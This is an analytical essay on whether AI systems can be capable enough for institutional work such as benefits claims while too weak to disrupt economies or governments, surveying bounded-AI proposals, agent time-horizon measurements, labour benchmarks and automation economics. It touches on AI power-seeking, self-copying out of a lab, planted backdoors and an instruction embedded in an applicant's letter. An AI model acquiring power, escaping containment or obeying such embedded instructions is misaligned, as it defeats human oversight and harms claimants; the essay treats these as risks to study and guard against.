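# Bounded-capability AI: whether a system can be useful to institutions without being able to disrupt economic and political order

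## The idea of a capability window

Bounded-capability AI is the idea that firms and public bodies could use AI systems that are competent enough for practical work but too weak to disrupt the economy or the state. An AI clerk in a benefits office, for example, would read an application, compare it with the applicant's tax and employment records, work out what the rules allow, and draft a decision for a human officer to sign. It could not break into the ministry's payment system, even if a criminal got hold of it and told it to. It also could not run the ministry, because it would be unable to draw up a budget, bargain with the treasury or carry out a plan over several months.

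A capability window is the range of ability in which a system can do a given job in an institution but cannot cause a given kind of disruption. The floor of the window is the least ability the job requires. The ceiling is the ability at which the disruption becomes possible in society as it stands. A system is a *bounded AI* if there are good grounds to say in advance what it cannot do. Whether the idea is useful depends on whether the floor is below the ceiling, and whether anyone can keep a system inside the window while developers improve their models and customers connect them to more tools.

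Neither question has a single answer. Each job has its own floor, since sorting the post takes less ability than deciding a routine claim, which takes less than hearing an appeal. Each harm has its own ceiling, since forging a thousand applications takes less skill than breaking into the payment system, and far less than seizing control of a government. If *F* is the floor of a job and *C* is the ceiling of a harm, a window exists for that pair when *F* < *C*. If the ministry wants a clerk that is safe with respect to a whole list of harms, *F* has to be below the lowest *C* on the list. The same clerk could be well below the ceiling for coups but already above the one for fraud.

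The words "in the society as it stands" matter too. If the payment system has an old, unrepaired fault, a fairly weak program can exploit it. Once engineers repair the fault, the ceiling rises, although no AI system has changed. The number of copies in use also matters. An AI clerk that misreads a rule in one office wrongs that office's claimants, but if the ministry runs the same model everywhere, the error reaches every claimant in the country within days, even though no copy is more capable than before.

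### The Bounded AI proposal

The most explicit version of the idea comes from *Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 piece by Mateusz, a researcher at the AI risk research group Convergence Analysis. Mateusz supposes that the world will not slow AI down much and will not learn in time how to make arbitrarily strong AI safe. He does not claim that either is true, but wants a strategy that would still work if both were. Mateusz sees the danger in systems whose effects on the world have no known upper limit and which nobody can interrupt. One way to avoid that danger is not to build such systems, and to show that some safer kind delivers enough value to make up for what people forgo.

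Mateusz defines the safer kind of AI using a space with one dimension for every AI capability, where each system is a point. Some combinations of capabilities are enough for a catastrophe, and they form a region to avoid. Other combinations are enough to deliver a significant part of the benefits that people expect from superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans. Mateusz calls the area between these two thresholds the "Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities". (Mateusz calls the lower edge of the catastrophic region the "floor", but it is called the ceiling here.) The proposal rests on the conjecture that people can safely get the key benefits of superintelligence from systems that never leave this zone.

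When capability has many dimensions, a system can be very strong in one and weak in others, and Mateusz assumes that systems in the zone will have this "spiked" profile. On a single scale from weak to strong, every gain in usefulness would also bring the system closer to the ceiling. One of the worked examples is a laboratory assistant that looks for new drugs. It has to understand the literature, translate it into a search over chemical structures, and design and run tests on cells or small lab-grown organs. It must lack a good model of human psychology, which it could use to manipulate people, and the computer engineering skills to copy itself out of the laboratory.

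In Mateusz's scheme, a specification for such a system states how large its effects can be inside and outside its domain, and how readily people can interrupt them in each place. The system is bounded if the specification is enough to infer that deploying it will not cause unacceptable damage. The limits on outside effects should be stricter, because people generally control a domain better than they control the rest of the world. Interruption is a second layer of protection for systems that are near the ceiling or whose position is uncertain. It depends on people noticing harm before it becomes unacceptable and then being able to stop it, which is plausible for a robot arm in a laboratory but less so for an AI benefits clerk whose mistakes surface as complaints two months later.

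Whoever writes the specification also has to understand the domain well. Mateusz therefore rules out handing over AI safety research, where the downside is large and understanding is poor, except for subtasks that people can reliably oversee or check.

Both of Mateusz's thresholds are higher than the ones that matter for a benefits office. The lower one is a large share of the benefits of superintelligence, but the office only needs correct decisions on claims. The upper one is catastrophe and loss of human control, but a collapse in the job market or a rigged election would count as disruption well before that point. With both thresholds lowered, the window may be wider or narrower than Mateusz's, so proving or disproving that the Goldilocks Zone exists would not settle whether there is a window for the benefits office.

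The main threat to the conjecture is what Mateusz calls a high-risk domain, where the capabilities that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those sufficient to cause unacceptable damage. People who know about the harm and mean well would not bother to deploy a system that can do harm but little good. But when a system can do a lot of both, the promised benefit encourages unjustified optimism, and safety work goes to short-term threats to the company's reputation. Mateusz thinks such domains are common, and lists self-driving cars, software for life-critical systems, medical research and psychotherapy.

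The proposal's own example of a programming agent illustrates the difficulty. (An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with little human input between steps.) The agent must be capable of software engineering, but its forbidden capabilities include deliberately introducing backdoors and vulnerabilities. A programmer who can find and repair a vulnerability already has most of the skills needed to write one. Most systems capable enough to be useful in this domain are therefore also capable enough to be dangerous, and capping a different capability, such as persuasion, doesn't change that.

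As evidence that an AI system can be strong at some tasks and weak at others, Mateusz points to the uneven models of early 2025. OpenAI's o1 answered doctoral-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses optimally, and OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that writes long reports from web searches, failed at adding four-digit numbers. These weaknesses were accidents of one generation of models, which makes them a poor foundation for a safety case, and Mateusz concedes that it is unclear how long the existing limitations will last. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is better evidence. It is extremely useful to biologists and will not bring about an existential catastrophe on its own, so at least one system falls within the window. But most office work requires language and general knowledge, which AlphaFold does not need and which are the hardest kind of ability to keep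 narrow. Evidence from human psychology is mixed. Scores on different mental tests rise and fall together, which suggests a common core of intelligence, yet people with dyscalculia struggle with arithmetic while their general intelligence is intact.

Mateusz leaves open whether the zone exists, how large it is, and how stable it is. Stability here concerns how likely a system comfortably inside the zone is to cross the upper edge later. A system might cross because it learns or modifies itself, or because people alter it or its surroundings change.

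A reader commenting under Mateusz's post asked why everyone would stop at bounded systems, even if they prove valuable. The commenter argued that convincing the leading laboratories would not be enough, because progress will continue until many actors can build powerful AI that does not share human aims, and one of them soon will. The reply was that people judge the risks and benefits of AI partly by the kind already in wide use, so a successful safer kind might change their views, though not easily. This answers at most half of the objection. A thriving market in bounded systems could make large companies less interested in building anything stronger, but the commenter was worried about the least cautious actor, who would be the last to be influenced by a change in opinion.

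### Three kinds of limit

Mateusz insists that the abilities of the whole system matter, rather than those of the model alone. Software that lets a model plan, use tools and act in a loop gives it new abilities, while monitoring its reasoning and blocking certain behaviour can take abilities away. A system can gain some abilities and lose others at the same time.

Much of the writing on limited AI confuses three kinds of limit. Suppose the ministry says that its AI clerk "can't" empty the payment system. It might mean that the clerk lacks the skill to find and exploit a fault in the software (a limit on ability), that the clerk's account has no access to the system (a limit on permission), or that the developers trained the clerk to refuse and it reliably does (a limit on disposition). These limits fail for different reasons. A limit on ability fails when the supplier ships a better model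 or a customer adds tools. A limit on permission fails when a manager, tired of delays, grants access. A limit on disposition fails when a user finds a phrasing that gets round the training, or when the training never produced the tendency that the developers thought they saw.

The three also depend on each other. Mateusz notes that controls added after training work only if the model is too weak, in the relevant respects, to get around them. A locked account will contain a clerk that knows nothing about hacking, but it may not contain one that could have broken in from outside. Permissions therefore need a limit on ability, and without one they protect less as the model gets stronger. A clerk that has the skill and the access, and is held back only by its disposition, may well be safe, but it isn't weak in any sense and is above the ceiling.

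### Earlier versions of the idea

Tool AI, an early and influential proposal, would restrict what a system may do without limiting what it is able to do. Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set it out in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity that studied the dangers of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. He wrote that a tool and an agent both first calculate which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given a data set *D*. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, with the likely consequences of *A* and some alternatives, whereas the agent executes *A*. Programmers can leave out the execution wherever they can separate it from the calculation. Karnofsky thought that an extremely intelligent machine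 could run this way and be both extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

Karnofsky also expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI, because nearly all existing software worked that way. But in March 2025, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) reported that major companies were putting vast resources into autonomous systems and had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". Karnofsky had heard the argument that people would build agents to outrace their rivals. He answered that anyone who did so would be ignoring ordinary caution out of greed, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Governments could use such measures to deal with agents, but his answer gives no reason to expect fewer of them.

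The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, explained why the pressure is so strong. Part of the explanation is economic and rests on Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only some of its steps get faster. If human checking takes up a share *h* of the total time, and the machine's part becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

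which can never exceed 1/*h*, however fast the machine. With a human responsible for half the delay in a trading system, the system can at most double its speed. An officer who accounts for a tenth of the time on each benefit claim caps the gain at tenfold. The better the AI, the more the human costs. The human may also stop adding anything: in chess played by human-computer teams, Gwern dates to around 2007 the point at which victories increasingly came from exploiting the human partner's mistakes.

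Gwern's other argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can also choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which outside resources to consult. He gives a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act and so behave as a tool. He notes that this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help. The proof also has a gap when applied to the capability window, because it compares the best agent with the best tool, while a benefits office needs only a clerk above the window's floor. The economic argument is harder to answer, since an office that uses a tool still pays the officer's salary, however good the tool is. Gwern allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, and both matter most to public bodies.

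A later version of the objection no longer assumes that developers can freely choose whether to build an agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not anyone wanted an agent. If that is right, withholding a system's permission to act does not remove its disposition to act.

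The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's notion of a limited AGI (artificial general intelligence) restricts ability directly. According to *Limited AGI*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, a system that carries out tasks of limited scope may need only limited material and cognitive powers. The precaution is to never run a dangerous search for solutions, rather than to run one and hope the answer is harmless. The entry gives two obstacles. First, more power helps with almost any goal, so a capable system has a reason to acquire it, and the designers would have to block that tendency wherever it arose. Second, a general system has no separate modules for thinking about cars and planes that engineers could set to different strengths, because the same machinery produces both skills. This second obstacle also applies to Mateusz's spiked profiles, since one ability can be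 capped on its own only where the underlying machinery is separable, and no one can tell where that is without a good picture of the internals.

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), K. Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a way to separate AI capabilities deliberately. Developers would start with an AI that can improve other AI systems and have it produce the most compact system that can still learn in a general way. Making the system compact removes facts about the world, since they take up space and a learner does not need them in advance. Developers would then train copies of this learner in one speciality each and control what information they receive. The result might be a superhuman designer of hypersonic aircraft that knows nothing of language or politics. Withholding information can limit even a very intelligent system, which cannot, for example, guess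 the words of a language it has never encountered. Drexler admits that for informal knowledge of the world, it may be extraordinarily hard to judge what a system could infer from what it has. He also warns that people can assemble safe components into a risky system. If a ministry buys one narrow program to read claims, another to write letters and a third to move money, it may be using a combination that nobody has tested.

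*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) developed this into a general picture of advanced AI as a collection of services that perform tasks, with no need for a single mind at the centre. The picture still includes agents, which Drexler described in a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, as useful products of many kinds. He also said that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" plays the role that "general" plays in AGI. The picture fits office work fairly well, since institutions already divide labour this way. But a comprehensive set of services can together do whatever a general agent can do, so the set as a whole has no capability ceiling. The remaining question is who may combine the services and for what purpose.

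Aguirre combines several of these strands. He defines full AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and present-day Tool AI as anything that does not combine all three. In *Engineering the future*, the essay's ninth chapter, his mildest cases have one property each: an auction-bidding bot is autonomous, a small language model is general, and the Go program AlphaGo is highly capable. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and take serious effort to manage. He would use legal caps on computing power, among other measures, to keep developers from combining all three. For systems that act on their own, he wants a guarantee on the scope of their actions, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. This is close to the demand for good grounds in the definition of a bounded AI, and engineers in other safety-critical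 fields already meet this standard.

The scheme is useful for sorting systems, but its capability ceiling addresses only one kind of harm, the loss of human control. Aguirre says that Tool AI would still be highly disruptive. Even with AGI ruled out, he expects huge displacement of labour over several years, along with better scams and personalised manipulation. He thinks society could "probably" manage tools of roughly early-2025 strength, given the will and the coordination. A system can stay within all of Aguirre's limits and still be well above the level of capability that would disrupt the labour market.

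By late 2025, a version of the idea had reached Microsoft. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, announced a new research team and a goal, which *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes as AI "carefully calibrated, contextualized, within limits". He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission". His proposal combines every kind of limit. The systems are to be specific to a domain, which sounds like a limit on ability. They are also to have "real restrictions on autonomy", which is a matter of permission, and to be on humanity's side, which is a matter of disposition. Suleyman does not say which of these limits is supposed to hold if the others fail, or what test would show that a system had gone too far.

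Suleyman's main example is Microsoft's diagnostic system, which reached 85% on the published case challenges of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where he puts human doctors at about 20% at most. He expects such domain-specific systems to pose less severe control problems. But he calls the system an orchestrator, a program that coordinates the work of models. If those models are general, only the product is narrow, and a customer with access to the same models could build something else. Suleyman also sees a collective action problem, because less safe designs may develop faster and operate more freely. He says that overcoming it will take coordination across companies and governments.

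## What an AI system needs to be able to do to work in an institution

An AI system that handles benefit claims needs to do much more than answer questions about benefits law. A ministry could test one on a thousand old claims, each with its papers in order, and count how often it reaches the same decision as the officer did. A high score would show that the system knows the rules, but real claims don't arrive in order. An application may lack a payslip, the employer may have changed its name since the last tax return, and a covering letter may mention in passing that the applicant has moved in with her sister. The system has to recognise that the move is relevant, find out whether the sisters share their bills, request the payslip, and return to the case three weeks later.

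Much of the extra capability is needed to handle exceptions. A fairly weak AI clerk can still be useful if it recognises odd cases and passes them to an officer, but it does harm if it treats them as ordinary, because the officer then has no reason to check them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that tasks in real workplaces often depend on other tasks and other people, that goals change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether the result was any good. AI systems still seem weaker at this sort of work. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, released results on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models did worse than humans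 at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are not much like assessing a benefit claim, but they have no automatic check on the answer, which is also true of deciding whether two sisters form one household.

The clerk also has to stay within the authority the ministry has delegated to it. For instance, it may propose writing off a debt, but only a senior officer may write it off. Account permissions can enforce that rule, but if the clerk can email claimants, no setting will stop it from promising one of them something it has no power to grant. To avoid that, it has to understand its own role. It also has to understand that when an applicant's letter includes an instruction to approve the claim, that instruction is part of the evidence and carries no authority.

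The clerk must also keep a record of its work. The officer who signs the decision, and any tribunal that hears an appeal, need to see which payslip the clerk used, which version of the rule it applied and what it did about the missing document. Without a usable record, nobody can defend the decision, even if it is correct.

However capable an AI system is, an officer has to be responsible for the decision, because a tribunal can't question the system under oath and the ministry can't discipline it. The officer needs enough time and knowledge to overrule the system's draft. A mediocre draft that an officer can check in five minutes is therefore more useful to the office than a brilliant one that takes an hour to check.

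### How errors add up

Suppose that a claim takes *n* steps, that the clerk gets each step right with probability *p*, that the steps are independent, and that one uncorrected mistake spoils the decision. The clerk then completes the claim correctly with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, it gets a 100-step claim right 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it does so 90% of the time. To get 99% of these claims right, it needs 99.99% accuracy per step, which is a hundredth of the error rate at 99%. Clerks with 99% and 99.99% accuracy would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

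The harshest assumption here is that one mistake spoils everything, and it is also the one an institution can change. If somebody checks each step and catches nine errors in ten, a 1% error rate becomes 0.1%, and the share of correct claims rises from 37% to 90% with the same clerk. The check has to be independent, because a second copy of the same model will tend to miss the same errors.

Small error rates also matter at scale. If a ministry decides a million claims a year with an AI clerk that gets 99% of whole claims right, it will make 10,000 wrong decisions a year. Human officers make mistakes too, so the system's error rate should be compared with theirs. But human mistakes vary from one officer to the next, while a model's tend to fall repeatedly on the same kind of claimant.

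### Time horizons

METR measures how long a job an AI agent can manage, with human time as the yardstick. Skilled people do each task against the clock, or a researcher estimates the time if nobody has a successful run. Each AI system then attempts each task several times, typically eight, as METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, explains. METR fits a curve to the results:

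*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). A 50% horizon of two hours means that the model has a one-half chance of success on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish them in ten minutes.

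An office that needs decisions right nearly every time cares more about the 80% or 99% horizon than the 50% one, and would like to calculate the first from the second. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple rule for this. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every second. Success then falls exponentially with length, the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, and the horizon for any success rate *p* is

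*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × ln(*p*)/ln(0.5)

If the chance of failure is the same in each minute of a task, doubling the task's length squares the agent's chance of success. The agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, should then be 0.322 of its 50% horizon, its 90% horizon about a seventh, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord took this model's good fit to METR's early data as a hint that long tasks are chains of subtasks, where failing any one means failing the whole task, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

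Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's older suite of 170 tasks, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Ord's rule predicts a much longer 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

By February 2026 Ord had given up the assumption of a constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he credits a reanalysis by Hamilton (2026), who fitted a Weibull curve, exp(−(*t*/λ)ᵏ), to METR's data. The risk of failure is constant when the extra parameter, *k*, is 1, and falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Even with the same 50% horizon, the two curves give very different horizons at high success rates.

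| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 93 min | 44 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 44 min | 12 min | – |
| 99% | 4 min | 15 seconds | – |

The Weibull curve is closer but still off. A human-like *k* of 0.37 would err in the other direction, giving about 13 minutes. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to be more human-like than earlier models and was puzzled that its fitted *k* was about the same as theirs, which he suspects is due to noise.

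Some of the gap may come from the curve fitting. METR fits an S-shaped curve that puts the chance of failure on very short tasks near zero, which Hamilton calls an "illusion of perfection". When a model fails a few easy tasks, the whole fitted curve flattens, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR tested this effect on a later model, Opus 4.6, by changing all its results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to just over 2 hours. Other curves that METR considers reasonable cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Applying the largest corrections to Opus 4.5 would give a 50% horizon of 188 minutes and an 80% horizon of 54 minutes, and Ord's original rule would then predict an 80% horizon of 60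 minutes. A single curve might not produce both corrections, so this is an upper limit on how much of the gap the fitting can explain.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another reason not to rely on the exact figure of 27 minutes. For AI systems, 30-minute tasks are barely harder than 2-minute tasks, but difficulty rises steadily after that. A small difference in skill can therefore greatly change a horizon that falls between 2 and 30 minutes.

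A falling curve also doesn't show what happens inside a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curve can arise even if each task has its own constant risk of failure, as long as some tasks are riskier per minute than others. The agents that survive into the long tasks would then appear to have become less likely to fail. The paper uses repeated runs of the same task to separate the two explanations. For five frontier models in METR's older data, the runs are evidence against a falling risk, but this relies on assumptions that can't be verified from the data. In the newer data, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times.

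The gap between 93 minutes and 27 is a good reason to distrust any conversion from one success rate to another, though it doesn't show how agents fail. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and that we can't tell from the data which curve is right. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". An office that needs a 99% success rate has to measure it on its own claims.

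### Results on real work

METR's tasks are mostly software and research problems that a program can score, and few carry a penalty for mistakes. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, was designed to be closer to paid work. Its tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. In October 2025 the best models' finished work was approaching the experts' in quality.

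In the same month, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported in *Remote Labor Index* that the best agent could do 2.5% of the work they gave it. They had bought 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The projects had taken professionals a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours to complete, and their median cost was $200. The agent received the client's brief and files. Trained evaluators compared its work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time.

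Both results can be right because the benchmarks test different kinds of work. A GDPval task is a single piece of work common to many professions, such as a memo, while a Remote Labor Index project is a whole commission, often in design or video, where one broken file can ruin the result. The second is closer to what a ministry would need if it wanted to hand over a case and get back a decision. Scores on the index are also rising quickly. Less than eight months after its release, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some of the rise comes from better software around the models.

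Scores are higher on a newer test, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers 122 long professional workflows with checkable outcomes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9%. Its average score is 77.4%, which suggests that it often does most of a job but gets part of it wrong. An office would have to discard such work unless it had an officer who could finish it.

Even these tests make the systems look more capable than they are in one respect. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that need contact with other people, and Brand and Burnham (2026) observe in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not imply that AI can do a whole profession. The writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from data released by OpenAI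 and Google that agents manage far shorter tasks in those companies' own work than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is widening. His case rests on those two firms because he has little or no comparable data from Anthropic.

When AI does much of an organisation's work, the effect on output is relatively easy to measure in software development, because programmers' work is recorded. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not. Autocomplete raised the number of code changes by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. Releases of finished software rose by only about 30%. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps across four app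 marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

They explain the shrinkage by human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. At zero the two work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and at high values either will do. A standard production function shows how tight 0.25 is. If AI effort *A* and human effort *H* carry equal weight, output is

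*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI effort (*A*) and human effort (*H*) both start at 1, unlimited AI effort raises output by only 26% while human effort stays fixed. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the result agrees with Gwern's point that the human share of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest.

The gain also depends heavily on whom the researchers count. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) tracked 160,000 developers and estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States and had raised code contributions by 3.6%. Demirer and colleagues looked at people who had adopted the tools, including the latest autonomous agents, so one would expect a larger effect. In both studies, writing more code with AI led to a much less than proportional increase in results.

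### Lowering the floor by redesigning the work

A ministry can use an AI clerk that can't reliably handle a whole claim by dividing the work into stages and having an officer check each one. If a claim takes a hundred steps and the clerk gets each step right 99% of the time, it will fail nearly two claims in three on its own. Divided into ten stages of ten steps, the same claim has about a 90% chance of being right at each stage, so on average about one stage in ten needs redoing. The office gets a correct decision if the officer catches the mistakes and sends those stages back, which takes ten short but careful checks per claim. Replacing free-form letters with structured forms would also help, by removing some of the steps at which the clerk could go wrong.

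The office can also choose which cases the clerk sees. Repeated runs suggest that this would work better than average success rates imply. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs the model either succeeded every time or failed every time, against about 60% if the runs were independent. Zhao also cites work showing that the 50% horizon shrinks by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4 when a model must succeed on all four of four runs. It would shrink by a factor of 4 if the failure rate were constant and the same for every task. Failure therefore depends largely on the task, and less on chance. If a clerk handles simple wage claims reliably and claims from self-employed people badly, the ministry can discover this in a trial and send the self-employed to officers. Zhao warns that some of the agreement between runs may come from a shared faulty setup, and a trial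 only covers the kinds of claim that come up during it.

All this lowers the minimum capability the system needs, but it takes officers' time, which the ministry hoped to save. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose management wanted to double output with the help of AI. AI came to write about 90% of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before accepting them. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. Late in the period, the company also began approving some changes automatically. It kept up by bypassing its human reviewers,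 who had not become any faster. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance.

The company accepted those changes at the same rate as others, even though they were larger. This is mild evidence that the changes were sound, but the evidence is weaker because the people who accepted them had twice as much to read.

Open-source projects show a weaker version of the trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations that develop AI. Humans reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of the changes that did. The difference disappears when each contributor is weighted equally, so a few very prolific people probably account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made jointly by a human and an AI were closed without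 explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these joint changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. A benefits office would want the reverse, with the closest checks on the people who have the least authority to make the decision.

How capable an AI system must be for a given job therefore depends on how much supervision the institution will pay for. With officers who catch nine errors in ten, an AI clerk that is right 99% of the time at each step gets 90% of hundred-step claims right. Without the officers, it needs to be right 99.9% of the time at each step to do as well. A ministry that cuts the officers has to buy a more capable model and let it approve payments itself, because no officer is left to sign its drafts. Anyone who deceives the clerk can then get money out of the ministry without also deceiving an officer.

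## How limited AI can still disrupt jobs and financial markets

An AI clerk can replace a ministry's claims officers if it does the work passably and costs less than they do. For job losses, the ceiling of the capability window is hardly above the floor, because the ability that makes the clerk useful also lets it take over someone's job. One ministry letting forty officers go does not disrupt an economy, but several thousand employers doing the same within two years might, even with systems no better than the ministry's.

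### So-so automation

A mediocre machine can be worse for workers than an excellent one. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, explain why with a model in which each production task is performed by either people or capital (machines and software). Automation moves some tasks from people to capital, which reduces workers' share of income. This is the displacement effect. Automation also makes production cheaper, so output grows and employers want more people for the remaining tasks. This productivity effect is proportional to what employers save by switching, but the displacement effect occurs even if they save almost nothing.

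So-so technologies are good enough to replace workers but too weak to raise output much. The paper's example is automated customer service, which displaced human representatives although people generally consider it poor.

Suppose an economy produces $1,000 billion a year and pays $600 billion of that in wages. Employers then automate tasks they used to pay workers $60 billion a year to do. In the simplest version of the model, labour's share of output falls from 60% to 54% however good the machines are. Output rises by roughly the amount employers save, which is $3 billion if the machines are 5% cheaper than the workers and $30 billion if they are 50% cheaper.

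| | Before | 5% cost saving | 50% cost saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $1,000 bn | $1,003 bn | $1,030 bn |
| Labour's share | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Total wages | $600 bn | $542 bn | $556 bn |

The better machine reduces total wages by less, but output would still have to grow by 11% to bring them back to $600 billion. In practice, new investment and the invention of new tasks that people do better than machines make up some of the difference. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the effect of these new tasks the reinstatement effect. They estimate that in the United States between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour by 0.48% a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, the figures were 0.70% and 0.35%, and productivity grew more slowly. They infer these estimates from changes in each industry's labour share that the prices of labour and capital don't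 explain, so their method would count a fall with some other cause as automation.

The model gives a reason to doubt that weaker AI is safer for workers. A cap on ability could keep systems at the level where they are just cheap enough to replace people but raise productivity very little. A stronger system might raise it more, but it would also take over more tasks, and the model alone doesn't show which effect matters more. The productivity gain is also larger where workers are scarce and wages are high, because each replacement saves more. Acemoglu and Restrepo think this may be why automation has had better effects in Germany, Japan and South Korea, whose workforces are ageing quickly, than in the United States. An AI clerk would likewise do less harm in a ministry that can't fill its vacancies than in one that is a town's main employer.

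### How much AI adds to output

In 2024 Acemoglu used similar reasoning to forecast how much AI would add to the American economy in ten years. The estimate in Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, rests on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result about how savings in one part of an economy add up:

gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Acemoglu took about 20% of labour tasks to be exposed to AI, and assumed that employers would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with early AI assistants suggested that they cut labour costs by 27%, or about 14.4% of the tasks' total cost. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu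 then lowered the figure to 0.53%, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and later ones would be harder.

Two years on, both inputs look low. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, which has very different costs from a language model that any office can rent by the month. The savings came from assistants that suggested text for a person to use, whereas agents now carry out whole tasks. Doubling both inputs would quadruple the result to about 2.6%. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same two factors with a wider range of affected occupations, and projects a gain of 1.5% by 2035.

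*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the estimate leaves out the most important channels, above all research. If AI makes scientists more productive, it raises the growth rate itself, which a calculation of savings on existing tasks doesn't capture. This is a good objection to using the estimate as a forecast of AI's full effect, but it has less force for the AI clerk, which does no research.

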